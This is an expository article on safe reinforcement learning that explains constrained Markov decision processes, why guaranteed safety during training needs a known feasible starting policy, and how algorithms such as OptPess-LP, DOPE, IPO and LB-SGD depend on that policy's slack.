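# Safe reinforcement learning and the need for a starting policy that is already safe

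## What a feasible policy is, and why needing one first is a problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so that the policy earns more reward.

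Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost to the usual reward. The cost measures harm, such as contacts with obstacles or energy drawn beyond a limit, and the agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping the cost within a budget. Many algorithms come with a guarantee that the cost will stay within the budget during and after training. That guarantee usually depends on the agent starting with a policy that already keeps within the budget. An engineer can write such a policy by hand for a simple task, but for a harder task it is often what the training was supposed to produce.

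### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which most papers trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the CMDP as this ordinary process with a constraint attached. In one of the most popular versions the constraint is a ceiling on total cost, and the problem reads:

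maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is a policy, R(π) is its average total reward per episode (one run of the task from start to finish), C(π) is its average total cost per episode, and d is the budget. Some tasks have several costs, each with its own budget, and the policy must stay within all of them. The learner is usually given the budget but not the costs or the transition probabilities, so it has to estimate C(π) from the episodes it runs.

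A policy π is feasible if C(π) ≤ d. Its slack, d − C(π), is the part of the budget it leaves unused. A policy with positive slack is strictly feasible, and one with negative slack is infeasible.

In an invented example, a wheeled robot has to reach a series of goals on a cluttered floor. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, each step in which the robot touches a hazard adds 1 to the cost, and the budget is 25 per episode. The robot's untrained network drives more or less at random and averages a cost of 60, so its slack is −35. A cautious policy that averages 22 would be strictly feasible, with a slack of 3.

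Suppose the engineers choose a training method that requires a feasible start. Before the first update, they must supply a policy that averages 25 contacts or fewer, but the untrained network averages 60. To bring that average down, the network has to learn to recognise hazards and steer round them while it moves towards a goal. This is most of the task, and the network has to learn it before the engineers can use the method.

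A robot that stands still touches nothing, so its policy has a slack of 25 and is feasible by the definition. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* that real applications commonly offer a "do-nothing" policy of this kind. But many tasks don't. A drone in the air and a car in moving traffic, for example, have no harmless way of doing nothing. Even where such a policy exists, it teaches the learner very little, because a robot that stands still learns about only one patch of floor. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that a learner which runs only policies it already knows to be safe may never collect enough data to find good ones.

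### Safe at the end, safe on average, safe at every update

How much the starting policy matters depends on what the algorithm guarantees, and papers use "safe" for guarantees of very different strength. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2025) compares seven algorithms that improve a policy by following estimated gradients. Five bound the average constraint violation over training, and one guarantees that the last policy is feasible. Only the seventh, which Ni and Kamgarpour analyse themselves, keeps every policy during training within the constraints.

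A requirement to be safe at the end of training applies only to the final policy. The robot may hit hazards 60 times an episode throughout training, as long as that policy averages 25 or fewer.

Safety on average can hide repeated violations, although it sounds stricter. Suppose the robot's policy alternates between 45 contacts in one episode and 5 in the next. The mean is exactly the budget of 25, so the violations sum to zero, yet the robot is 20 contacts over budget in every second episode. Over 1,000 episodes, that makes 10,000 contacts too many. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) discuss this problem, called error cancellation, in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. It matters because primal-dual methods, a popular family of algorithms, do oscillate. They multiply the cost by a weight and subtract the result from the reward, raising the weight while the policy is over budget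 and lowering it while the policy is under. The policy overshoots in one direction and then in the other, and only the average settles down. Stradi and colleagues object that a car avoiding a collision today does not undo yesterday's crash.

Müller and colleagues therefore count only the excesses, so episodes under budget do not offset them, and they give a primal-dual algorithm whose total excess grows more slowly than the number of episodes. This is an improvement, although their proof covers only problems with finitely many states and actions. The algorithm still permits violations, which is why it can start without a feasible policy.

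The literature calls safety at every update "safe exploration." Ni and Kamgarpour define it as requiring every policy in the sequence from 0 to T to be feasible. Policy 0 is the starting policy, so, as they note, the condition cannot hold without a safe initial policy. The weaker guarantees can tolerate an unsafe start. If the robot makes 60 contacts in its first episode, that adds 0.035 of a contact to the mean violation over 1,000 episodes, and it has no bearing on a guarantee that covers only the end of training. Under safe exploration, the same episode violates the guarantee before the first update.

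The stronger guarantee also requires more samples. To come within ε of the best achievable reward, Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm needs a number of samples that grows as 1/ε⁶, against 1/ε⁴ for a leading method that guarantees zero violation only on average. At ε = 0.1, that is a factor of 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. These are upper bounds, and Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether safe exploration needs this many samples or their analysis is loose.

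Even safety at every update holds only with high probability, and it concerns only the expected cost of each policy. A policy that averages 20 contacts is feasible, but it may still make 40 in a single run.

### A feasible policy and a feasible region

For some tasks an average is the wrong thing to limit. Nobody wants a surgical robot to cut the wrong vessel within budget. Wachi and colleagues list seven ways of writing a safety constraint. In one of them the total cost must stay below the threshold in every episode, with probability 1. In another the cost must stay below a threshold at every single step, again with probability 1, and they associate that version with planetary exploration and medical treatment. (Li and colleagues also treat a constraint on individual steps, but theirs limits the expected cost at a step, so the label alone does not settle how strict a constraint is.)

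When a constraint has to hold in every state the agent visits, safety depends on the agent's current state rather than on a policy's average. Suppose the robot must now never touch the wall, and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second. At 2 metres per second, it needs 2 metres to stop. If it is travelling at that speed straight towards a wall 1 metre away and cannot turn in time, it has not yet broken the rule, but no policy can keep it from hitting the wall.

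Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, build their theory around cases like this one. Their example is a car that follows another too fast. It hasn't hit the car ahead yet, but its brakes are too weak to prevent a collision. A policy's feasible region is the set of states from which that policy will never violate the constraints. A robot that brakes late has a smaller region than one that brakes early. The largest possible region contains every state from which some policy could stay safe. A policy's region usually starts small and grows during training. Yang and colleagues show this on an emergency-braking task, where the trajectory of a policy trained for 50 steps eventually left the permitted states, while that of a policy trained for 10,000 steps stayed inside them.

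A policy can satisfy either notion without satisfying the other. The cautious policy with 22 contacts is feasible in the CMDP sense, although it hits things in every episode. A policy that inches back and forth beside the charging dock may never hit anything if the robot starts near the dock, but fail badly everywhere else. If the constraint is a budget for expected total cost, the learner must start with a complete policy whose average cost is within the budget. If the constraint must hold in every state, the learner must start with a policy and a set of states in which that policy is safe, and this set may be quite small at first.

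### Whether a feasible policy exists, and whether the learner has one

Nearly every theoretical paper on CMDPs assumes that at least one strictly feasible policy exists, which is known as Slater's condition. This condition is a property of the task, and assuming it is usually harmless, since there is nothing to learn if no policy can meet the budget. Assuming that the learner knows such a policy from the start is much stronger. Li and colleagues state that the existence of a strictly safe policy does not make learning safe if the learner doesn't know which policy it is.

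Papers use the name "Slater's condition" for two different assumptions, so readers have to check which one a paper means. Stradi and colleagues use it only for the assumption that a strictly feasible policy exists, and list the learner's knowledge of such a policy as a separate assumption. Ni and Kamgarpour use it for an assumption that also includes a known feasible starting point.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents two algorithms whose guarantees depend on what the learner knows at the start. The first needs a known strictly feasible policy and, with high probability, keeps every episode's policy within budget. The second needs to know only that such a policy exists and what cost it would achieve, and it limits the total violation to a constant. Stradi and colleagues and Li and colleagues find the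 same difference in their own settings. There is also a proof that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can both stay feasible throughout and learn well.

"Constant" here means that the total does not grow with the number of episodes, though it may still be large. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) tabulates the known bounds. In that table, the violation bound for the algorithm that Stradi and colleagues designed for this case grows with the fourth power of 1/ρ, where ρ is the largest slack that any policy can attain. Halving ρ therefore makes the bound sixteen times as large.

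Feasible policies also differ in their slack, which determines how much the learner may experiment. Zuo and Stradi distinguish the slack of the policy the learner has from the largest slack attainable, which may be far greater. A common technique, which they describe and refine, is to choose at random before each episode between the known safe policy and the experimental one, with the probabilities set so that the expected cost stays within budget. Before the robot has any data, it must allow for the worst case, which is a contact at every step, or 1,000 in the episode. If its safe policy is the cautious one that averages 22 contacts, it can run the untrained network in about 0.3% of episodes. If its safe policy is to stand still, it can do so in 2.5%, roughly eight times as many. Standing still is therefore rather a good policy to fall back on, though a poor one to improve step by step.

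In the episodes when the coin favours the untrained network, however, the robot hits hazards about 60 times. The mixture is feasible only because the definition averages over the coin. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), a paper on agents that can abstain from acting, identifies two assumptions that this kind of argument needs and calls them subtle but crucial. One is a limit on how bad a single step can be, and the other is a safe policy whose slack the learner knows. Both hold for a robot that bumps into plastic cones. If one contact could destroy the robot, a small probability of running the untrained network would give little reassurance.

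### Where the starting policy matters

None of this matters much when violations do no harm. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, distinguish offline training, in an accurate simulator or on a large set of recorded data, from training while the agent operates in the real environment. In the simulator, 60 contacts an episode do no damage and use only computing time. The engineers can start from the untrained network, let it crash throughout training, and care only about the final policy.

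The problem becomes serious when the agent learns on the real system, because its first policy has real effects just as its last one does. Liu and colleagues have in mind autonomous vehicles and power systems, where violations during learning may be unacceptable however good the final controller is. The same concern applies to treating patients and to live commercial systems. Stradi and colleagues, for example, mention agents that bid in advertising auctions and must not exhaust their budgets.

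Many projects fall between the two, with a policy that learns in simulation and then on the machine. Yang, Zheng and Li count these among the cases that need safe exploration, since the agent still faces uncertainty outside the region known to be safe. The robot might average 20 contacts on a simulated floor and 30 on a real one with less grip. Its engineers would then start the second stage of training with an infeasible policy, and they might not find out until after the contacts.

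## Why safety from the first action requires prior knowledge

Safe exploration requires the learner to choose a feasible first policy before it has any data, so it can only ensure that the choice is safe by using prior knowledge. A problem with two actions is enough to prove this.

### Two actions and two possible worlds

Suppose an episode consists of a single choice between action A and action B. In world one, A has cost 1 and B has cost 0. In world two, A has cost 0 and B has cost 1. The learner is given all of this information, but not which world it is in. A policy is then a number p, the probability of playing A, and its expected cost is p in world one and 1 − p in world two.

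With a budget of 0.3, world one requires p to be at most 0.3, and world two requires it to be at least 0.7. No value of p meets both requirements, so every possible first policy is infeasible in at least one world. A better algorithm can't help, because algorithms work on data and there is none before the first action.

Requiring safety only with high probability doesn't help much either. The learner could draw its first policy at random, but no draw is both at most 0.3 and at least 0.7, so the probabilities of these two outcomes sum to at most 1. One of them therefore has probability at most one half, and in the world where only that outcome is feasible, the first policy is infeasible at least half the time.

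Both worlds do contain a feasible policy. Always playing B costs nothing in world one, and always playing A costs nothing in world two. What is missing is a single policy that is feasible in both. In general, if W is the set of worlds that the learner cannot rule out, and C_w(π) is the expected cost of policy π in world w, then a safe first policy exists exactly when

min over π of (max over w in W of C_w(π)) ≤ d

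With a budget of 0.5, the policy p = 0.5 is feasible because its expected cost is 0.5 in either world, although the learner knows no more than before. Whether a learner can be safe without knowing which world it is in therefore depends on the budget and on which worlds are possible. The lowest expected cost it can guarantee rises quickly as the number of possible worlds grows. If nine of ten actions have a cost of 1, the other has a cost of 0, and the learner doesn't know which is which, its best policy is to choose uniformly, with an expected cost of 0.9.

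Papers often state this more strongly. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, call it a "mission impossible" to meet the constraints throughout learning with no other information. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, write that knowing a safe policy is necessary. Neither claim is strictly true if the budget is so generous that a policy chosen without prior knowledge can meet it, but such a budget is a weak constraint.

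Ignorance also leads to only a small violation in this example. With a budget of 0.3, a learner that starts at p = 0.5 is 0.2 over budget in its first episode. The cost it observes reveals which world it is in, so every later policy can be feasible. The learner can't achieve a total violation of zero, but it can easily keep the total to 0.2. However, if a cost of 1 represents a wrecked robot, the learner may not get a second episode.

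### The same obstacle in linear control

*Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2024) examines this problem for an agent that moves along a line. When the agent is at position x and applies a push u, its next position is a·x + b·u plus random noise. The agent doesn't know a or b, but at every step it must keep the expected next position, a·x + b·u, between a lower and an upper limit. One of the paper's examples is a drone that has to keep its distance from a target in unknown weather.

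If a and b could be any real numbers, Schiffer and Janson's system has a safe first action, but no second action is guaranteed to be safe. The system starts at position 0, where a push of 0 gives an expected next position of 0 whatever a and b are. That push teaches the learner nothing about a or b, and noise then moves the system away from 0, where every push is unsafe for some values of a and b. Schiffer and Janson write that no first action is guaranteed to be safe, but strictly speaking this is true only from the second action.

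They therefore assume that the learner knows an interval for each number. This is enough only if the intervals are sufficiently narrow. Suppose the limits are −1 and 1, and the learner knows that b is 1 and that a lies between 0.5 and 1.5. At position x its best push is −x, which leaves the expected next position somewhere between −x/2 and x/2. This is safe if x is between −2 and 2. At position 3, the possible values of a·x span 3 units but the limits are only 2 units apart, so no push is safe for all of them. If the interval for a were 0.2 wide, there would be a safe push at every position from −10 to 10.

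Schiffer and Janson also assume that the learner has an initial controller (their word for a policy) that keeps the expected position inside the limits by a small margin, starting from any position it is likely to reach. The margin shrinks as the number of steps grows. Apart from the margin, they say, the assumption only requires that the learner can identify some safe controller, and safe learning is "clearly impossible" otherwise. To their knowledge, nobody had worked out exactly how much prior information is needed.

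### Knowledge that can take the place of data

A learner can start safely if its prior knowledge rules out enough worlds that one policy stays within the budget in all the rest. Knowing a safe policy is the most direct way to meet this condition, because it rules out every world in which that policy exceeds the budget. The policy need not be good at the task. In the two-action problem, it could be a third action, C, with a cost of 0.2 in both worlds.

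Some papers assume that the learner knows a safe action for every state. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* that this excludes what they call potentially unsafe states, such as when a robot is already too close to a wall to stop. A safe seed is a weaker assumption because it covers only a small set of states or actions. To go beyond the seed, the learner must also assume that similar states or actions have similar costs.

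A learner that knows the dynamics can rule out worlds in which an action leads somewhere unexpected. This knowledge isn't sufficient alone, because the two-action problem has no dynamics to learn and is still impossible at a budget of 0.3. The learner must also know something about the costs, for instance that the only harm comes from touching walls whose positions are on its map.

A safety abstraction, a simplified model that keeps only the features on which the cost depends, can replace full knowledge of the dynamics. AlwaysSafe, an algorithm that Thiago Simão, Nils Jansen and Matthijs Spaan published in 2021, uses one. Bura and colleagues tested it on a small task with three states in a circle, where staying put costs 1 and moving on costs nothing, whatever the state. A learner that knows this can keep to a budget of 3 by staying put in at most three of the six steps, even if it doesn't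 know where its moves lead. Using the abstraction assumes that the cost depends on nothing it leaves out. AlwaysSafe never violated the constraint in this test, but Bura and colleagues note that it works only for tasks where the features that determine the cost can be separated out in this way, and that it has no bound on regret.

Another option is an emergency stop. MASE, an algorithm that Akifumi Wachi and co-workers proposed in 2023, is based on this approach. If the agent can always end the episode before a violation, it can avoid dead ends. The stop itself must be harmless, so this option again does not work for a drone in the air. The agent must also recognise the danger while there is still time to stop.

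All these kinds of knowledge give the learner a policy that it can show to be feasible in every world the knowledge doesn't rule out, either directly or after some planning. In this sense, Bura and colleagues are right that a known safe policy is necessary, although it need not be specified in advance.

### How a learner uses a known safe policy

A learner that runs only its safe first policy learns little about other policies, so it must eventually try some of them. Researchers have worked out how to do this in most detail for finite CMDPs, where the states and actions fit in a table.

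Liu and colleagues call their algorithm for this case OptPess-LP. The learner counts where each action has led from each state and averages the costs it has seen. It uses these figures to estimate any policy's cost, then pessimistically adds a margin for uncertainty. The margin shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n visits. If this total is within the budget, then with high probability the policy's true cost is too. The learner is optimistic about rewards, adding a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. Among the policies that pass the cost test, it runs the one with the highest estimated reward, including the bonus.

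At the start the margins are so wide that no policy passes the test, not even the known safe one. The learner runs the safe policy anyway, based on prior knowledge rather than the test. OptPess-LP keeps running it until the pessimistic estimate of the policy's cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget. For the cautious robot policy, with 22 contacts against a budget of 25, the midpoint is 23.5. By then some policies close to the cautious one also pass the test, and the learner can begin to improve.

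In DOPE, the algorithm of Bura and colleagues, the learner runs the known policy for a number of episodes fixed in advance. The margin on that policy has to shrink until it fits within the policy's slack. Because the margin shrinks as 1/√n, halving the slack means four times as many episodes. Apart from constants and logarithms, their bound on the number is

S²AH⁴/ξ²

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and ξ the slack of the known policy. One of their test tasks is media streaming, in which the agent chooses between a fast and a slow wireless service and tries to keep a buffer from running empty. The buffer has 21 possible levels, an episode has ten steps, and the budget allows the fast service in five of them on average. Their known policy uses it in one, so its slack is 4, and the formula gives about 550,000 episodes. With a slack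 of 1 it would give 8.8 million.

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, use a more flexible rule. Their learner falls back on the known policy only in episodes where the margin on that policy exceeds half its slack, and they prove that the number of these episodes grows only logarithmically with the total number of episodes. Their method also works for problems with too many states to list in a table, if rewards, costs and transitions are linear in a limited number of features.

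The slack continues to matter after this early phase. The best feasible policy may use the whole budget, in which case it can't pass a pessimistic test while any uncertainty about it remains. The proofs deal with this by using the coin-toss mixture again, this time between the best policy, with probability α, and the known safe one. Let the margins be u on the best policy and v on the safe one. The mixture passes if the spare budget of the safe policy covers the uncertainty about the best:

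(1 − α)(ξ − v) ≥ αu, so α can be as large as (ξ − v)/(ξ − v + u)

If the cautious robot policy has a slack of 3, with v = 1 and u = 10, then α is one sixth. If the safe policy is to stand still, with a slack of 25, the same values of v and u allow an α of about 0.7.

The regret bound follows from this. In the remaining share of episodes, 1 − α, the mixture loses the difference in reward between the two policies. That share is at most u/(ξ − v), or 2u/ξ once v is below half the slack. As data accumulate, u falls roughly as 1/√k by episode k, and these terms add up to about 2√K over K episodes, so the total loss grows as √K/ξ. The learner never has to compute the mixture, because its existence is enough to guarantee that a good enough policy passes the test. The bonus on rarely tried actions offsets the pessimism and is larger when the slack is small.

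### The price in regret and violations

The table compares results with and without a known safe policy. Yonathan Efroni, Shie Mannor and Matteo Pirotta published the OptCMDP algorithm in 2020. DOPE+ comes from *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which is also the source of the table's figures for OptCMDP. OptPess-PrimalDual is Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, and SUCBVI is Xiong and colleagues' algorithm. All the bounds leave out constants and logarithms, and the regret bounds for the safe algorithms also leave out terms that don't grow with K. T is the total number of steps, K times H.

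| Algorithm | What the learner knows | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | A safe policy and its cost | (H³/ξ)·√(S³AK) | 0 |
| DOPE | A safe policy and its cost | (H³/ξ)·S√(AK) | 0 |
| DOPE+ | A safe policy and its cost | (H²·⁵/ξ)·S√(AK) | 0 |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | Only the cost that some safe policy achieves | (H³/ξ)·√(S³AK) | Constant in K, with credit for episodes under budget |
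| OptCMDP | Only that a feasible policy exists | H²·S√(AK) | H²·S√(AK), counting excesses only |
| SUCBVI | Only that a feasible policy exists | H·√(SAT) | √(ST) + S²AH², counting every unsafe step |

Compared with OptCMDP, DOPE removes the violations and multiplies the regret bound by H/ξ. In the media-streaming task that is a factor of 2.5, and with a slack of 0.5 it would be 20. For DOPE+ the factor is √H/ξ, which comes to 0.8 in the same task. Forbidding violations can't really make learning cheaper, since a learner that may violate the constraint is free to run DOPE+ as well. The figure means that the older bound was loose. (Yu and colleagues also repair a step in the analysis of DOPE, which needs margins that never grow as data come in. The margins in DOPE can grow, so they substitute slightly larger ones that can't.)

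Researchers only partly know how much of the dependence on slack is unavoidable. According to Kitamura and colleagues, every existing algorithm with zero violations has regret that grows as √K/ξ, and nobody knows whether the factor 1/ξ can be removed. They cite a lower bound of 1/ξ² for bandits, which are problems without states. A small slack therefore certainly adds some regret, but the added amount may not increase with the length of training.

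If no safe policy is known, OptPess-PrimalDual comes closest to zero violation. It tightens the budget by an amount that starts large and shrinks over time, and it raises the weight on cost whenever a policy exceeds the tightened budget. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that early policies violate the constraint. Later policies stay under budget, and the bound subtracts their unused budget from the earlier excesses, so it permits the error cancellation that Müller and colleagues criticise. The bound's constant is also large. Its main term allows the maximum possible violation in each of roughly the first H⁴S³A/ξ² episodes. With the numbers of the media-streaming task, that is nearly 12 million episodes, and the bound gives no guarantee for any shorter run.

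Xiong and colleagues attach the cost to states and add up every excess at every step, with no credit for safe steps. Their learner begins by treating all actions as safe. Each time an action leads somewhere new, it updates its list of possible outcomes and works backwards to find the states from which danger is unavoidable. Such surprises can happen at most S²AH times, and each can spoil at most one episode of H steps, which explains the fixed term in the table. The term √(ST) comes from noise in the observed costs, and it disappears if every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by some minimum amount. (The abstract of the paper gives a regret bound larger by a factor of √H than the theorem in the table.)

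Xiong and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that keeps its regret below a small fraction of the maximum in all problems must, in some problem, accumulate violations of at least order √(ST). An algorithm can beat this bound only with prior knowledge, either of a safe policy or of something about the costs.

Bura and colleagues compared these methods experimentally, running each algorithm 20 times on each task. In media streaming, OptCMDP learned fastest and violated the constraint heavily. DOPE and OptPess-LP never violated it, but OptPess-LP kept returning to the known policy for so long that its regret was still growing linearly when DOPE's had begun to level off. Even with a guarantee of √K regret, an algorithm can evidently run for a very long time before its regret growth slows.

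They also varied the known policy. Less cautious policies, which have less slack, led to slightly lower regret, contrary to the formula. This is probably because the bound treats every episode spent on the known policy as a large loss, whereas a less cautious policy usually earns more reward during those episodes. The bounds are therefore a poor guide to which of two safe policies to supply.

### Is it reasonable to assume a known safe policy?

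Huang and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that many engineering applications already have a solution in use that engineers have verified to be safe, even if it performs poorly. They mention rule-based systems for driving and expert-guided settings for mobile networks. Where no such solution exists, they suggest bringing the cost below the threshold by imitating expert demonstrations or using policy gradients, which improve a policy in small steps. They correctly add that the assumption is common in the literature, but that is little evidence that it holds in practice.

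The argument from existing systems applies well to cases such as a controller that has run a network for years. Its operators know its cost, have a fair idea of its slack, and want to improve it without an outage, which is what the algorithms above offer. The argument applies less well to new machines and new tasks. Xiong and colleagues name driving and robot control as areas where a safe action may not always be available. The two papers therefore use driving as an example for opposite purposes, but they concern different things, since a driving system can have an acceptable average record and still get into situations with no safe action left.

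The experiments do not test the assumption that a safe policy is known in advance. Bura and colleagues obtained their known policies by using the true model, which the learner is supposed to lack, to solve each task with a budget one fifth the size. This made little difference because the tasks were so simple that never choosing the costly action would also have been safe. In a harder task, somebody would have to find a safe starting policy without the model.

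A mistake about the policy can also do lasting damage. Suppose the engineers give OptPess-LP a cost of 22 contacts for the cautious robot policy, its average in simulation, but the policy averages 30 on the real floor. With high probability, the pessimistic estimate never falls below the true cost of 30, so it never reaches the midpoint of 23.5. The learner then runs the policy in every episode, averaging 5 contacts over budget, and never switches to a better one. Liu et al. and Kitamura et al. note that the learner can estimate the slack itself, but it does so by running the policy, which is harmless only if the policy is feasible.

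Learning from recorded data is a more promising substitute. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) demonstrates this on real hardware. A policy was first trained on a fixed dataset, with a penalty for straying beyond what the data cover. Learning then started from this safe policy and reached near-optimal performance while staying within the constraint throughout. This is good evidence that the starting policy can be learned instead of supplied ready-made. The method still requires a dataset, which has to come from an operator, an earlier controller or a period of less careful exploration.

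Lowering the constraint cost by policy gradients is the weakest of the three suggestions. The method runs an infeasible policy and its successors until the cost is low enough. This does no harm in a good simulator, but the resulting policy may fail on the real system, as the cautious robot policy did. On the real system, the method violates the constraint during the period that safe exploration is supposed to protect. It is an option only where early violations are acceptable, and in those cases the learner could have started without a safe policy anyway.

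## Barrier and Lyapunov methods: what they do with the starting policy

OptPess-LP and DOPE work only if the states fit in a table. A robot with a camera needs a neural network instead, which the learner usually improves in gradient steps, small changes to the weights in the direction that raises reward fastest. Barrier and Lyapunov methods try to keep the policy within budget throughout this training. A barrier method divides by the current policy's slack, while a Lyapunov method distributes the slack among the time steps of an episode. Both calculations need positive slack, and they go wrong in different ways when the starting policy is infeasible.

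### A penalty that grows near the budget

Interior-point methods come from mathematical optimisation. They look for the best solution from inside the permitted set, and a penalty that becomes infinite at the edge keeps them there. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who designed OptPess-LP.) Their algorithm, Interior-point Policy Optimization, maximises

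R(π) + log(d − C(π)) / t

where d − C(π) is the slack and t is a positive number that the engineers choose. In place of R(π), the program uses the objective of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training method that discourages large changes to the policy in any one update. A task with several costs has one logarithm for each.

The logarithm changes slowly while there is plenty of slack and falls to minus infinity as the slack approaches zero. Its effect on training is easier to see from its gradient. By the chain rule,

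gradient of log(d − C) / t = ∇C / (t × (C − d)) = −∇C / (t × slack)

where ∇C is the gradient of the cost. At each update, the learner therefore follows the gradient of the reward minus the gradient of the cost, with a weight of 1/(t × slack) on the cost. Primal-dual methods have to search for this weight during training, but here it follows directly from the slack. For the robot with a budget of 25 contacts and t = 20, the weights are:

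| Average contacts | Slack | Weight against cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.01 |
| 22 | 3 | 0.017 |
| 24.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 25.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 60 | −35 | −0.0014 |

At 20 contacts the cost has little weight, while at 24.9 its weight is 50 times as large. The learner settles where the weight equals the reward from one more contact. If that reward is 0.1, it settles at a slack of 0.5, or 24.5 contacts. The half contact it gives up is worth 0.05 in reward, which equals 1/t.

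Liu and colleagues state more generally that, with m constraints, the barrier reduces reward by at most m/t if the optimal policy is strictly feasible. Taken literally, this condition excludes the common case in which the best policy uses its whole constraint budget. But the proof only requires the policy that maximises the barrier objective to be strictly feasible, which it always is, because the logarithm is undefined elsewhere.

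A more serious weakness is that the proof assumes a policy with zero gradient is the best policy for that weight on cost. This is valid for convex problems, but training a neural network is not one. The theorem also uses PPO's objective as the reward, and that objective only approximates the true reward. So m/t is a fair estimate of the reward lost to the barrier itself, but it doesn't show that IPO finds a good policy or that the policies during training are feasible.

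### The barrier with an infeasible start

The robot's untrained network averages 60 contacts, so its slack is −35, and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. The gradient formula still gives a result, but with the wrong sign. Since C − d is now +35, the barrier adds ∇C/700 to the update, which raises the cost. Software that applies the usual rule for differentiating a logarithm can return this gradient without reporting an error, whether the policy controls a robot or is a language model. The effect is weak at 60 contacts and strongest just above 25, a range the policy has to pass through to become feasible.

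Noise can cause the same failure in a policy that is feasible. Suppose the number of contacts varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 10, and the learner averages 100 episodes before each update, so the standard error is 1 contact. If the policy's true average is 24.9, about 46% of batches will average above 25, and each of these reverses the push. For the cautious policy, whose true average is 22, roughly one batch in 700 will average above 25.

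Liu and colleagues say little about infeasible starts. They write that if the policy violates a constraint, the learner must first adjust it to satisfy the constraint, because the penalty is minus infinity. But an infinite penalty has no slope, so it gives the learner no direction for that adjustment. Their pseudocode accepts any initial policy and begins barrier updates without checking that the policy is feasible or first finding one that is.

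This probably mattered in the IPO experiments. In Point Gather, a simulated agent moves around a square containing two apples and eight bombs, and the constraint limits how many bombs it collects. In one experiment the limit was 1 bomb per episode, and the randomly initialised policy collected about 0.8, so it was feasible from the start. IPO reduced this to about 0.25 and earned nearly as much reward as PPO did with no constraint. The limit in the main experiment was 0.1, so if its runs started from the same kind of random policy, they started at about eight times the limit. IPO still learned to satisfy the constraint, but the paper does not explain how the program handled the logarithm of a negative slack.

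### Steps that shrink with the slack

Even from a feasible start, a long enough step can jump over the barrier and produce an infeasible policy. IPO uses a fixed learning rate and has no mechanism to prevent this. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) introduces LB-SGD, which uses the same barrier, with a weight η in place of 1/t, but makes the step length depend on the slack.

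Before each update, the learner runs a batch of episodes with the current policy and estimates its slack and the gradients of reward and cost. It then takes a cautious figure for each quantity that affects safety. For the slack it uses α, the lower end of a confidence interval. For the rate at which cost changes along the planned direction, it uses an upper bound, θ. It also needs M, a limit on how sharply that rate can itself change, which the engineers must supply. The learner then moves the weights by a distance of at most

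α / (2θ + √(αM))

Over this distance the cost can rise by at most α/2, so the new policy keeps at least half of the old slack. From 3 contacts the slack may fall to 1.5, then to 0.75, and so on, but it never reaches zero. (The algorithm also limits the step to keep the barrier's own gradient from changing too much, which can make it shorter still.)

Suppose θ is 10 contacts per unit of distance and M is 4. A robot with a slack of 25 may move its weights by at most 0.83. With a slack of 3 the limit is 0.13, and with a slack of 0.03 it is 0.0015.

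The argument is by induction, with each policy feasible because the previous one was. It therefore needs a feasible first policy, and Usmanova and colleagues assume that the learner has one whose slack is at least some positive number β. Ni and Kamgarpour, who adapted LB-SGD to constrained Markov decision processes, make the same assumption. If α is zero, the permitted step is zero and the algorithm stops. If α is −35, the formula contains the square root of a negative number. LB-SGD thus has no valid step from an infeasible start, a failure that is easier to notice than a gradient with the wrong sign.

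In their experiments, Usmanova and colleagues add a safeguard against noise. When the measured slack falls below a small positive floor, the program uses the floor in its place to compute the barrier's gradient. The floor also changes how an infeasible policy is updated. With a floor of 0.01 and η = 0.05 (the same as t = 20), the robot at 60 contacts would get a weight of 5 against cost, with the correct sign, and a reasonably sized update would make it hit fewer things. Perhaps IPO's program did something similar in Point Gather. However, the safety theorem would not cover any policy run before the cost came back within budget.

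### Why a barely feasible start hardly helps

A starting policy with a slack of 0.03 contacts is strictly feasible, but the learner can do very little with it. The learner can take only short steps, and it must also establish that the slack is positive at all. If contacts vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 10, the learner needs about 44 episodes to show that a slack of 3 is positive by a margin of two standard errors, and about 440,000 to show the same for a slack of 0.03.

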